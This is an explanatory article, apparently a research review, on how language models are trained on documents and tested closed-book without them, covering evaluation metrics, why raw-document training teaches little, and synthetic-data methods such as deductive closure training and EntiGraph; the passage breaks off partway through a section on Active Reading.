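# Closed-book knowledge incorporation: training a language model on documents and testing it without them

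## What does it mean to test a model on a document it can no longer see?

A language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the text it receives when someone uses it. A fact from a document can therefore reach an answer in two ways. Someone can paste the document into the prompt or train the model on it beforehand. Changing a model's weights so that it can use a document's content without having the document in its prompt is called knowledge incorporation. Researchers check whether this has worked with a closed-book test. They ask questions about the document without putting it in the prompt or giving the model a search tool, so a correct answer has to come from the weights.

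Researchers train models on documents partly for practical reasons. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encode Once, Answer Many* that a model has to process a document in its prompt again for every new question, which takes more computation the longer the document is. They also note that accuracy tends to drop as prompts get longer. Training the model on the document removes the need to include it in the prompt, but each new document then usually needs its own training run.

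### One passage, three conditions

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is a reading test built from Wikipedia. Crowdworkers read paragraphs from 536 articles, wrote 107,785 questions about them and highlighted the text that answered each one. One paragraph lists the main forms of precipitation as drizzle, rain, sleet, snow, graupel and hail. A question about it names five of these and asks for another, and the answer is "graupel".

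With the paragraph in the prompt, the model only has to find the word missing from the question. Without the paragraph, and before any training on it, the model may still answer "graupel", because plenty of other writing about the weather contains the word. Researchers then train the model on the paragraph and ask again, still leaving the paragraph out of the prompt. If the answer was wrong before training and is right afterward, the training probably made the difference. If it was right both times, researchers can't learn anything about the training from that question. Another question on the same paragraph is what causes precipitation to fall, and current models almost certainly don't need the paragraph to answer it.

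Accuracy over a whole set of questions has a floor, measured without the document and before any update, and a ceiling, measured with the document in the prompt. After a useful update, accuracy without the document should fall between the two.

### How a document gets into the weights

A language model is trained on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gives "gravity" a probability of 0.5 after "falls under", the loss there is 0.69, and if it gives 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The training procedure adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss, then moves on to the next piece of text. Pretraining repeats this over a very large corpus.

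Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts. When those texts are plain documents and the loss is still the next-token loss, it is called continued pretraining. Fine-tuning can also use question-answer pairs, and some recipes combine the two. For example, *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) describes a first stage on document chunks and their paraphrases, then a second on question-answer pairs in which only the answer tokens count towards the loss. Continued pretraining was developed on collections far larger than a small set of documents. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) lists earlier projects in medicine, law, code and mathematics that used between 15 billion and 620 billion tokens. Yang's own corpus of 265 articles and short books has 1.3 million.

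Changing every weight for every document is expensive, so many experiments train a LoRA adapter instead. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses

W + BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 32 together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. A scaling factor α/r multiplies the added term, so the layer computes Wx + (α/r)BAx for an input x. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the SEAL method, uses a rank of 32 and an α of 64 for single passages, which doubles the adapter's contribution. Because W never changes, an experimenter can discard the adapter and start again with the next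 passage.

Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. The system searches a store of documents and puts the passages it finds in the prompt. This resembles the ceiling condition, except that the search may return the wrong passage.

Knowledge editing does change weights, but one fact at a time. As Yang describes it, editing starts from a fact written as subject, relation and object, and several of its methods find the part of the network that stores the fact and rewrite only the weights there. For the weather paragraph, an editor would have to write out an entry such as (graupel, is a form of, precipitation), then another for each further fact. Learning from a document starts from running text, with no list of facts made in advance, and training adjusts whichever trainable weights lower the loss. The test is also broader, since questions may cover anything the document states or implies.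 Yang considers editing effective for isolated facts but unsuited to a whole corpus.

### From general knowledge to a given document

The term "closed-book" comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer's *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020). They compared a system that can consult outside text to a student taking an open-book exam, and a model given only the question to a student taking a closed-book one. They fine-tuned versions of T5, a Google language model, on question-answer pairs from three trivia and web-search datasets, without the documents that came with the questions. Accuracy rose with model size. Their best model reached 35.2% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, against 41.5% for the strongest retrieval system in their comparison.

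That experiment measured what the model had retained from pretraining as a whole, rather than from any particular document. Its design also had a weakness, which Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) showed with another model, BART, in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* After fine-tuning on question-answer pairs, BART answered 30.0% of the test questions in WebQuestions, one of the same datasets. But 604 of the 609 correct answers they analysed also occurred among the answers in the training set, so much of the apparent recall could have been reuse of those answers.

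Wang and colleagues therefore turned to SQuAD, which they said nobody had yet used closed-book. It suited them because only about 1% of its test questions resembled a training question, and every question came with a passage they could use for training. BART scored 1.5% on SQuAD before training on the passages and 1.8% after. Zweiger and colleagues later used SQuAD the same way because, they said, their model could understand the passages when it saw them but could not reliably answer the questions without them.

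Reusing SQuAD's questions has a drawback. The crowdworkers who wrote them had the paragraph in front of them, and some of the questions depend on it. One asks which Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty, without naming the university. A model could have learned that passage perfectly and still fail, so the questions may account for part of the gap between its score and the ceiling. Yang addressed this when adapting QuALITY, a reading test on long articles, by adding the article's title and author to each of 4,609 questions.

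### Floor, ceiling and normalised gain

The floor on SQuAD is far from zero for recent models. It was 32.7% for the model Zweiger and colleagues used. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining data is public. They searched the 97 million web documents in that data for answers to SQuAD's validation questions and found answers to 70.9% of them. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights got 1.5% of the remaining questions right. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-weight model scored 39.7% on closed-book SQuAD after training on ordinary text and 1.9% after training on anonymised text. These results suggest that nearly all of the floor is knowledge the model had before the experiment began.

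A raw score after training therefore says little by itself. Suppose one model goes from 20% to 60% and another from 60% to 80%. The second has the higher final score and the first has the larger rise. The normalised gain asks what share of the missing answers the training supplied:

normalised gain = (after − before) / (1 − before).

For the first model this is 0.40/0.80 = 0.5, and for the second 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. Each now answers half of what it used to miss. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) took the measure from Richard Hake's study of physics teaching. It is negative when accuracy falls. They calculated −0.26 for one SEAL configuration that left accuracy at 13.8%, well below where it started.

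The formula for normalised gain measures improvement against a perfect score, which may not be attainable. Yang found that GPT-4 answered 51.3% of the QuALITY questions without the articles and 86.1% with them. If training on the articles took such a model to 70%, the normalised gain would be 0.38, but the update would have closed 54% of the gap between those two scores. Either figure is defensible if the author says which one it is, but both are net figures. A rise from 40 correct answers to 58 could mean 18 new ones, or 30 new ones and 12 lost, and only a question-by-question comparison can show which happened.

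Prior knowledge also affects the ceiling, the model's accuracy with the passage present. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out that this accuracy cannot show whether an answer came from the passage or from the weights. Gu and colleagues found that even with the right passage in the prompt, their models did better on questions whose answers had also appeared in pretraining.

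A cleaner test uses invented text or text written after the model's training data ends. The floor then drops to what the model can guess, and most of any rise must come from the update. Experimenters should still measure the floor, since some answers in new documents can be guessed. With older text, they can instead filter out questions that models answer correctly without it. For *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long case files, three models attempted all 1,604 candidate questions without the files, and a question counted as guessable if at least two of them gave the right answer. The final set has 1,414 questions. The paper acknowledges that the three models score low on this set partly because it was selected using their failures, and a fourth model might know more of the answers.

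### Deciding whether an answer is right

Rajpurkar and colleagues scored SQuAD answers in two ways. Exact match gives a point only if the answer equals one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words, regardless of their order. It equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer.

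People scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1. They lost points mostly by highlighting slightly longer or shorter phrases than the reference, such as "monsoon trough" instead of "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match scores that answer 0, while F1 scores it 0.67 because its precision is 1 and its recall is one half. But F1 also gives 0.67 to the wrong answer "19 October 1521" when the reference is "19 October 1512".

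Exact match penalizes a closed-book model even more, because the model composes its answer instead of copying a phrase from a passage. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers that exact match had marked wrong and judged only 62% to be real errors. Twenty differed from the reference only in phrasing, and another 20 were correct but missing from the list of accepted answers. The remaining 17 were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing which date or article was meant. Adjusting for these three problems raised the model's score from the mid-thirties to 57.8.

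Later studies loosen the rule, and the metric's name does not always show how. Gu and colleagues count an exact match if a reference answer appears anywhere in the output. *Data Quality over Capacity* accepts an answer if it contains the reference, if the reference contains it, or if F1 reaches 0.74. The paper describes this metric as lenient and favourable to short reference answers. If the reference answer were "gravity", a response that named gravity along with two wrong causes would pass under either metric.

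Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of phrasing, but with four options a model can score 25% on average by guessing blindly. If GPT-4 either knew an answer or guessed at random, its 51.3% on QuALITY would mean it knew about 35% of the answers. The real figure could be lower, because the options can give hints and picking out a right answer is easier than producing one.

Many recent studies use another language model to grade the answers. Zweiger and colleagues give GPT-4.1 the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and ask for a yes or a no. A correct answer must fully convey the reference without contradicting it, but may include extra detail. Other judges follow stricter instructions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on obscure facts that sources describe differently. Its judge grades recall as complete, partial or failed, and a single incorrect item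 makes the answer a fail.

Measured accuracy depends on how answers are scored. Gu and colleagues applied both exact match and a model judge to the same outputs, on SQuAD questions whose answers were in the pretraining data. Without the passage, one 2.2-billion-weight model scored 16.7% by exact match and 22.8% by the judge. With the passage, it scored 72.1% and 77.9%. The passage adds about 55 points under either scorer, but accuracy without it is more than a third higher under the judge. Changing the judge may also affect scores. Cheong and colleagues repeated part of the SEAL experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of GPT-4.1 and a shorter set of instructions, and did not check how far the two judges agree. Their comparisons among their own methods are sound because they used the same judge throughout, but a difference of a few points from SEAL's published scores could come from the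 grading alone.

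## Why does training on the passage itself teach so little?

BART gained only 0.3 percentage points on SQuAD from training on the passages, and SEAL's experiments use training on the raw passage as a baseline. Usually the model memorises the text but can't use the information in it. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) points out that large models can easily memorise a small set of documents and reproduce them in full. But a model can continue a passage from any point and still fail a simple question about it. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) distinguishes memorisation, such as remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France", from knowledge, which is information the model can use regardless of its original wording.

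### One sentence, token by token

*Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a sentence from the Wikipedia article on the film *Oppenheimer* to show why documents are hard to learn from. The sentence, "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame", comes after sentences about the director, the cast and the plot.

Suppose each word in "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" is one token. During training, the model predicts each word from all the text before it. Grammar nearly determines "was" and "by", and "handled" has only a few likely alternatives, so the fact affects the loss mainly at "Jennifer". If the model gives that name a probability of 0.001, the loss there is 6.9. A few passes over the article might raise the probability to 0.99 and reduce the loss to 0.01. "Lame" is then easy to predict from "Jennifer".

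Training can lower the loss at "Jennifer" in more than one way. The model could learn to associate the name with *Oppenheimer* and film editing, or with the words that precede it in this article, such as a mention of a 1954 security hearing followed by "Editing was handled by". Either association makes the name probable in that position, and every pass presents the same words in the same order, so we can't tell from the loss which one the model relies on.

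The difference appears when someone asks, "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?" The question includes the film's title and mentions editing but has none of the surrounding article, so only the first link helps. To form that link, the model has to connect "editing" with a title that appeared much earlier, because the original sentence doesn't name the film.

### Biographies of people who don't exist

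Real facts make it hard to tell which kind of link a model has formed, because the model may have seen the same question in its pretraining data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this by inventing 100,000 people. Each person's six-sentence biography gave their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city in a fixed order, with each sentence drawn from about 50 templates. The first sentence gave the person's name, and the rest used pronouns.

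Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on the biographies, mostly using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half, whose biographies had also been in the training data.

Models trained on one biography per person predicted the first token of an attribute correctly more than 99% of the time when they had the preceding text. After full fine-tuning, they answered questions about the people in the fine-tuning half almost perfectly but averaged 9.7% accuracy on the other half. Their best result on that half was 33%, for birth dates, the only attribute that always came directly after the name. Some of the other correct answers may have been guesses, since always answering "New York" gets 13.7% of the work cities right.

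Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies and kept the model and the training settings the same.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

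Shuffling the sentences once lowered accuracy, probably because the birth date no longer always followed the name. Training on five different orders raised accuracy a great deal, even without new wording. With several orders, the sentence before each attribute keeps changing, so the person's name is the only dependable clue to the attribute.

To check this explanation, Allen-Zhu and Li looked for where the models stored each attribute. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activations. They kept the model's weights fixed, apart from a small adjustment to its input layer. They fed in a biography and applied the probe at several points before the employer's name. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe identified the employer about 2% of the time until the position immediately before the name, where accuracy jumped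 to nearly 100%. The model had in effect learned that someone with this birthday and university works for this company. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was nearly perfect from the first position, before any attribute had appeared.

A second probe received only the person's name. Its accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions across versions of the data. This is good evidence that models fail to answer questions when their weights don't link the attribute to the name. The models could recite the attributes, so they had stored them in some form, but they couldn't retrieve them to answer a question.

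Only some of the people needed several biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, each with five reworded and shuffled entries, and fine-tuned on questions about this new group. Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though those people still had one biography each. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. The model seems to have learned a way of storing biographical facts from the varied biographies and then applied it to everyone.

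### Questions before documents

Pretrained models have already been trained on text about many subjects in varied wording, so they might store new facts better than models trained from scratch. Jiang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, and the opening sections of 256 Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. The 7-billion-weight model answered 9.5% of the questions correctly before training on the articles and 72.2% with the article in the prompt. After training, it answered 27.6% correctly without the article, closing 29% of the gap between those two scores.

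Training on the articles had brought their perplexity down to about one. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a value near one means the model gives almost every token a probability near one. The model could recite the articles but still missed nearly three-quarters of the questions. Jiang and colleagues call this the "perplexity curse".

The usual remedy is to fine-tune on questions afterwards. The researchers had another 1,720 film articles with questions, and when they trained the model on all the articles and then on these questions, accuracy on the test films reached 30.3%. When they instead trained it on the questions about the other films, then on those questions together with their articles, and finally on the test articles, accuracy rose to 48.1%, or 62% of the way from floor to ceiling. The model saw no questions about the test films during training.

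The recipes in this comparison differ not only in order but also in how often they repeat the questions. A closer test of order kept each film's questions and article together during the preparatory stage and varied only which came first. Accuracy on the test films was 38.2% with questions first and 27.2% with articles first.

The order of questions and articles probably matters because each update builds on what the weights already hold. Suppose a model has already learned from questions to name a film's editor from its title. When it later trains on "Editing was handled by" in an article about a new film, one way to lower the loss is to strengthen the link from title to editor, which a question can also use. If the articles come first, the model may already have lowered their loss through links to the surrounding text. Later questions about other films then do little to change how it stored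 these facts.

Jiang and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. Accuracy stayed at 30.2% when they repeated the test articles during the question stage, so the problem was not that the model forgot the articles during that stage. Giving the answer words more weight in the loss did not help as much as learning the questions first, so the benefit of learning them first does not come just from drawing attention to the important words.

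Allen-Zhu and Li saw a similar effect when they mixed the biographies with questions about half of the people from the start. Accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even with one biography per person. The model learned the answers to the training questions first, and its recall of the biographies caught up later. Mixing everything together helped Llama 2 less, giving 39.4% accuracy. A Wikipedia article is harder to learn from than six template sentences. The benefit of the preparation also depends on the subject. When Jiang and colleagues prepared the model with questions and articles from fields other than film, using a slightly simpler version of their recipe, accuracy was 36.9% instead of 45.4%.

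### What one exposure does

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how well a model knew individual facts after each training update. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, and inserted invented passages into its data, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. The model saw 40 passages ten times in identical words, 40 ten times in different words, and 40 only once. Repeats came 100 updates apart. After each update, the researchers measured the log-probability the model gave to the final words of test sentences. Some sentences came straight from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some required combining several facts.

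The log-probability rose soon after each exposure and then began to fall. The rise was largest for copied sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for combinations. It was also larger on average for the first exposure than for later ones. The 7-billion-weight model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-weight model, but a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one pretrained on 170 billion.

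These gains have to add up before the model will give the right answer. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one in two means increasing its log-probability by about 13. If a fact appears too rarely in training, each gain fades before the next one arrives, and the total never gets that high.

The fading follows a regular curve. For a 7-billion-weight model partway through pretraining, each tenfold increase in the number of updates since the peak removed about 25% of the original gain on copied sentences after identical repeats, and 21% after reworded ones. Chang and colleagues extrapolated that the whole gain would disappear after roughly 100 billion further tokens with identical repeats and 230 billion with reworded ones. For paraphrased test sentences, both figures were around 90 billion.

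These figures come from OLmo's very large batches, which held 2,048 sequences each. A batch is the set of texts the model processes before each update. With batches of 128 sequences, the gain on copied sentences would last only about 3 billion tokens. Training on a few documents usually uses small batches, so the shorter figure is probably the better guide.

### Repeating or rewording

Chang and colleagues found little benefit from rewording. Identical repeats produced larger immediate gains than reworded ones on all three kinds of test sentence, but those gains faded faster, and by the end the two were about level. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, by contrast, rewording and shuffling raised accuracy tenfold.

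Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, attribute the conflict to batch size. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 short sequences, while Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 longer ones. Lee and colleagues varied the batch size while training OLMo 2 models on documents published after those models' original training data ended. These documents made up part of each batch, and general text filled the rest.

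When trained on the original wording with a batch of 64, the 7-billion-weight model got better for about 20 exposures at completing statements it had to infer from the documents, then got sharply worse. When the training cycled through the original and nine paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40 exposures. With a batch of 256, the original wording did nearly as well as the paraphrases on these inferences and slightly better on facts the documents stated outright. Lee and colleagues think that the extra general text in a large batch limits overfitting, as paraphrases do in a small one. Rewording should therefore matter most when someone fine-tunes a model on a single passage, with a small batch and often no general text. Paraphrases slightly harmed the 1-billion-weight model, so their effect also depends on model size.

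Another experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that a model can get much better at reciting facts while improving little at answering questions about them. They resumed OLMo 2's pretraining with a batch size of 1,024 and added the documents for 100 updates. The log-probability of correct completions to factual statements rose by 6.3, making a typical completion more than 500 times as probable. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts rose only from 34.3% to 37.2%, or to 37.5% with paraphrases. When they replaced the documents with blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages based on them, the completions were less probable than after training on the originals, but accuracy reached 42.3%.

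Training can also vary the words before a fact without rewriting the document. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) replaced random input tokens with other tokens and left the tokens to be predicted unchanged. With the *Oppenheimer* sentence, a model might have to predict "Jennifer" after "Editing was giraffe by" on one pass and after a different altered version on the next. Ordinary training on the documents raised Mistral 7B's average accuracy from 13.8% to 17.6% on four collections, including technical manuals and descriptions of fictitious companies. Training with random replacements raised it to 27.7%.

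The damaged text adds no facts or rewording, so the improvement supports the idea that models tie facts too closely to the exact words before them. But noise can also reduce overfitting in other ways. The model also still answered only 27.7% of the questions correctly. On the company descriptions, combining noise with paraphrases worked better than either alone.

*PASTA* (2026) hypothesizes instead that a model may represent one meaning in several parts of its network, and that repeating the same text may update only some of them. Lee and colleagues' measurements partly fit this, since paraphrases changed the weights more than repetition did. But adding the blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages produced better results with smaller weight changes than paraphrases alone, so the amount of change can't be the whole explanation.

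### Would longer training be enough?

Too little training explains some weak results, but not all of them. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of passes and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. More passes and higher rates usually improved accuracy, until the rate was high enough to cause overfitting. But their model reached only 27.6% accuracy even after they had driven the loss almost to zero, and the heavier training also made it worse at answering older general-knowledge questions.

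This objection is even weaker against other experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li gave a 682-million-weight model 1,350 passes over the biographies and tried many fine-tuning settings, but it still couldn't answer questions about the other half of the people. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) tuned the number of passes over the QuALITY articles and the share of general text mixed in. Llama 3 8B's accuracy still fell slightly, from 39.5% to 38.2%. They suspect that heavy training on a narrow collection harmed the model's general command of English, and that a single phrasing of each fact limited what it could learn, for example by teaching a relation in only one direction. Pulivarthi and colleagues chose when to stop training by checking the model on separate questions, so training too long doesn't explain their 17.6% either. In one of their collections, the loss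 on those questions was lowest within seven passes and then rose steeply.

The best number of passes differs between studies, partly because the researchers measured different things. Jiang and colleagues counted correct answers, while Lee and colleagues' limit of 20 exposures and Pulivarthi and colleagues' seven passes refer to the probability of the correct answer. The average probability can fall while the number of correct answers rises, if the model becomes very confident in its remaining mistakes.

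In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) make the best case for repetition. They trained pretrained models to memorise invented pairs of names joined by a meaningless symbol, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" After just one pass over 50 of the 100 pairs in each set, with a single question wording, a 1.5-billion-weight model reached 76% accuracy on pairs it had seen only with the symbol.

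More memorisation before question training improved accuracy. In a set of 100 facts about authors, the model could recite every pair after six passes, and question training then gave 89% accuracy on new wordings. Ten passes raised this to 98%. Even one pair with one question, repeated eight times, gave 75%. The method worked on all eight models tested, which had 1 billion to 14 billion weights.

So repetition doesn't by itself prevent a model from answering questions about a fact, at least if the model is pretrained. But Wu and colleagues' training text also removed the difficulty that documents create. Only the other person's name and the symbol came before "Cody Ross", so the model had nothing else to link it to. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, four other facts came between the person's name and the employer, and repeating the text could strengthen the link between the employer and any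 of those facts.

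## What kinds of generated text help a model learn a document?

Varied wording can keep a model from tying a fact to the words around it. Few documents exist in several versions, so researchers put a document in a language model's prompt and have the model write more versions. They call this text synthetic data and the model that writes it the generator. The generator can be the same model that later trains on the text.

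Methods differ mainly in what they ask the generator to write. Take an invented passage:

> The Calder Bridge opened in 1931. Its engineer, Ines Moran, had earlier designed the lighthouse at Port Vell. In 1954 a flood destroyed the eastern span, and the town rebuilt it in steel.

| Request | What a generator might write |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the passage | Ines Moran, who had already designed Port Vell's lighthouse, engineered the Calder Bridge. It opened in 1931. The town rebuilt its eastern span in steel after the flood of 1954. |
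| List implications | The Calder Bridge was about 23 years old when it lost its eastern span. Ines Moran worked on both a lighthouse and a bridge. |
| Write questions and answers | Who engineered the Calder Bridge? Ines Moran. What destroyed its eastern span? A flood in 1954. |
| Relate two entities: Ines Moran and the 1954 flood | The flood of 1954 destroyed the eastern span of the bridge that Moran had engineered, more than two decades after it opened. |
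| Propose a study strategy and apply it: make a timeline | Before 1931: Moran designs the lighthouse. 1931: her bridge opens. 1954: a flood takes the eastern span, and the town rebuilds it in steel. |

The original sentence about Moran doesn't name the bridge, and no sentence in the original mentions both Moran and the flood. The rewrite puts Moran's name next to the bridge's. The text about two entities also connects her with the flood, which a rewrite wouldn't necessarily do.

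### Implications

Training a model on a statement makes that statement more probable but may leave its consequences improbable, even though the same model can often work them out when the statement is in its prompt. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, but can work it out when given the years of his birth and death. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. The paper's method has the model write out such consequences and then trains it on them.

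The model receives a seed statement and a prompt to generate several implications of it. The prompt includes a worked example, which infers from a sentence about Cleopatra that Ptolemaic Egypt had a female ruler. The model also receives a second prompt to generate similar-looking statements that contradict the seed. In an optional check, the model then decides whether each statement follows from the seed or contradicts it.

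Next, the model estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The method then labels every statement true or false, choosing the most probable consistent combination of labels. If the seed is true, its implications must be true and its contradictions false. With one seed, one implication and one contradiction, five of the eight possible combinations are consistent, because a false seed puts no constraint on the other two statements. Finally, the model trains on the statements labelled true.

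The labelling matters most when the model writes its own seeds. On CREAK, a test of factual claims, it raised accuracy from 77.5% to 83.5%. When the seed comes from a trusted document, the method treats it as true and discards whatever conflicts with it.

Akyürek and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on MQuAKE, which pairs deliberately false "new facts" with questions that combine each one with other knowledge. After training on ten of these updates alone, the model answered 0.7% of the questions correctly. Training on their implications as well raised this to 20.0%. Accuracy reached 41.7% when the model first listed related facts and then combined them with the update. The prompt's example combines the update that Stephen Hawking was born and raised in Russia with the fact that Moscow is Russia's capital, which makes Moscow the capital of Hawking's home country.

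Those figures come from few questions, and the standard errors for the two generated versions are five to seven points. The benefit was smaller with 1,000 updates, where training on the updates alone gave 4.1% and the two kinds of implication together gave 15.4%.

Results also depend on what the generator writes. In another test, the model trained on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" and then had to name Karen Lawrence's child. Accuracy was 2.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3% after training on implications, although the generator had written the reversed statement for only 22% of the pairs. For sentences that put a person before a description, it wrote the reverse only 6% of the time, and accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 10.7%. But the share of reversed statements is only loosely related to accuracy. When the description came first, the generator reversed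 43% of the sentences, yet accuracy reached only 15.7%.

### Text about pairs of entities

Deductive closure training starts from single sentences, but an article contains many facts that a generator could relate to one another. A generator asked only for the article's implications may keep producing the most obvious ones. EntiGraph, the method Yang and colleagues developed for their work on QuALITY, produces more varied text by changing the request each time.

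EntiGraph first prompts the generator to list the important entities in an article, which can be people, objects or concepts. It then gives the generator the article and two or three of these entities, and has it write about how they relate in the context of the article. For a QuALITY article on American dentistry, for example, the generator writes about the connection between fluoride and enamel. An article with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so one article can yield many different prompts.

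Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn the articles into 455 million tokens of text, about 350 times their original length. They trained Llama 3 8B on this text for two passes, with some general text mixed in. Its accuracy when tested without the articles rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, a normalised gain of 0.28. Training on the original articles had slightly lowered accuracy.

Accuracy rose roughly log-linearly with the amount of synthetic text, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. Paraphrases produced with three fixed prompts improved accuracy more slowly. Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrases, by which point accuracy was clearly behind, so this experiment doesn't show how much more paraphrases would have helped.

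The model could also use the articles for tasks other than multiple-choice questions. After further training to follow instructions, it could summarise an article from its title and author. When asked for a longer summary, a model trained on the original articles mostly added false claims. The EntiGraph model added more of the article's main points and only slightly more false claims.

GPT-4 already knew some of the answers, so it might have passed on knowledge of its own. To check this, Yang and colleagues generated 334 million tokens with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much weaker model. As the amount of text grew, accuracy rose at the same rate as with GPT-4's text, though it was always lower. GPT-4's own knowledge therefore probably doesn't explain the trend. Yang later wrote that the work had raised the question of whether the model was genuinely learning or distilling a stronger teacher,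 and used no such teacher in a follow-up project on pretraining.

### How text can help without adding facts

Everything a generator writes comes from the document or from what it learned in pretraining. Yang and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how rearranging a document's content could still be useful.

Suppose a document involves V entities and states a relation from one entity to another with probability λ/V, where λ is greater than 1. Each entity then has about λ stated relations. Suppose also that training is pure memorisation, so the model knows exactly the pairs it has read.

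At each step, the generator picks two entities, x and y, at random and looks for a chain of stated relations leading from x to y. If it finds one, it writes a text linking x directly to every entity on the chain, and the model memorises those links. Otherwise it writes nothing. In the bridge passage, a chain leads from Moran to the bridge to the flood, so the generator can link Moran directly to the flood.

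No amount of text can teach a pair that no chain connects, but chains connect far more pairs than the document states. When V is large, the share of connected pairs is about

C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1)).

Here ρ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1, and it is the probability that chains from an entity die out after a few steps. The square appears because chains must be able to leave x and to reach y. If λ is 2, ρ is about 0.20 and C about 0.63. A document with 1,000 entities then states only 0.2% of the possible relations, but generated text could eventually make about 63% of them explicit.

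The share the model knows after t steps is approximately

p + C(1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ),

where p is the share the document states. Pairs of type k make up a fraction μ(k) of those still to be learned, and each step has a probability aₖ of teaching any one of them. The chance that such a pair is still unknown after t steps is therefore (1 − aₖ)ᵗ. A link that lies on many chains has a high aₖ and usually appears early, while one that lies on few takes much longer. Accuracy first grows in proportion to the amount of text, then log-linearly, and finally levels off.

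This formula closely fits the QuALITY results up to 455 million tokens. The fit only modestly supports the theory, because a sum of several exponential curves can match many smooth shapes. Allen-Zhu and Li's results with reworded biographies also show that paraphrases help, whereas the theory implies they would be useless because it assumes the model learns every stated relation. Generated text probably helps both by making implied relations explicit and by making stated facts easier to retrieve.

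Akyürek and colleagues argue more generally that a generator answers better with relevant information, called a seed, in its prompt, so training on its output can transfer some of that advantage to the weights. They show that this works on average if the seed helps enough to make up for the chance that it is wrong. If at least 80% of the seeds are correct, a correct seed must make the right answer at least 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as likely. If the seed is a trusted document, any improvement is enough. The proof assumes unlimited generated text and training until the model reproduces it perfectly, so it shows that the approach can work but doesn't predict how much a real experiment will gain.

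### Letting the model choose how to study

EntiGraph uses the same kind of prompt for every document. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) instead prompts the generator for strategies for studying each one. These might include making a timeline for a historical article or linking a technical one to familiar ideas. The generator then applies each strategy to the document separately, using a second prompt, and the model trains on the results.

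Lin and colleagues asked the generator for strategies in two ways. In the general version, they asked for document-specific strategies that would help someone remember the whole document. In the task-specific version, they told the generator to prepare for a trivia competition. The generator first writes questions covering the whole document, then a strategy for memorising the kind of information needed to answer each question.

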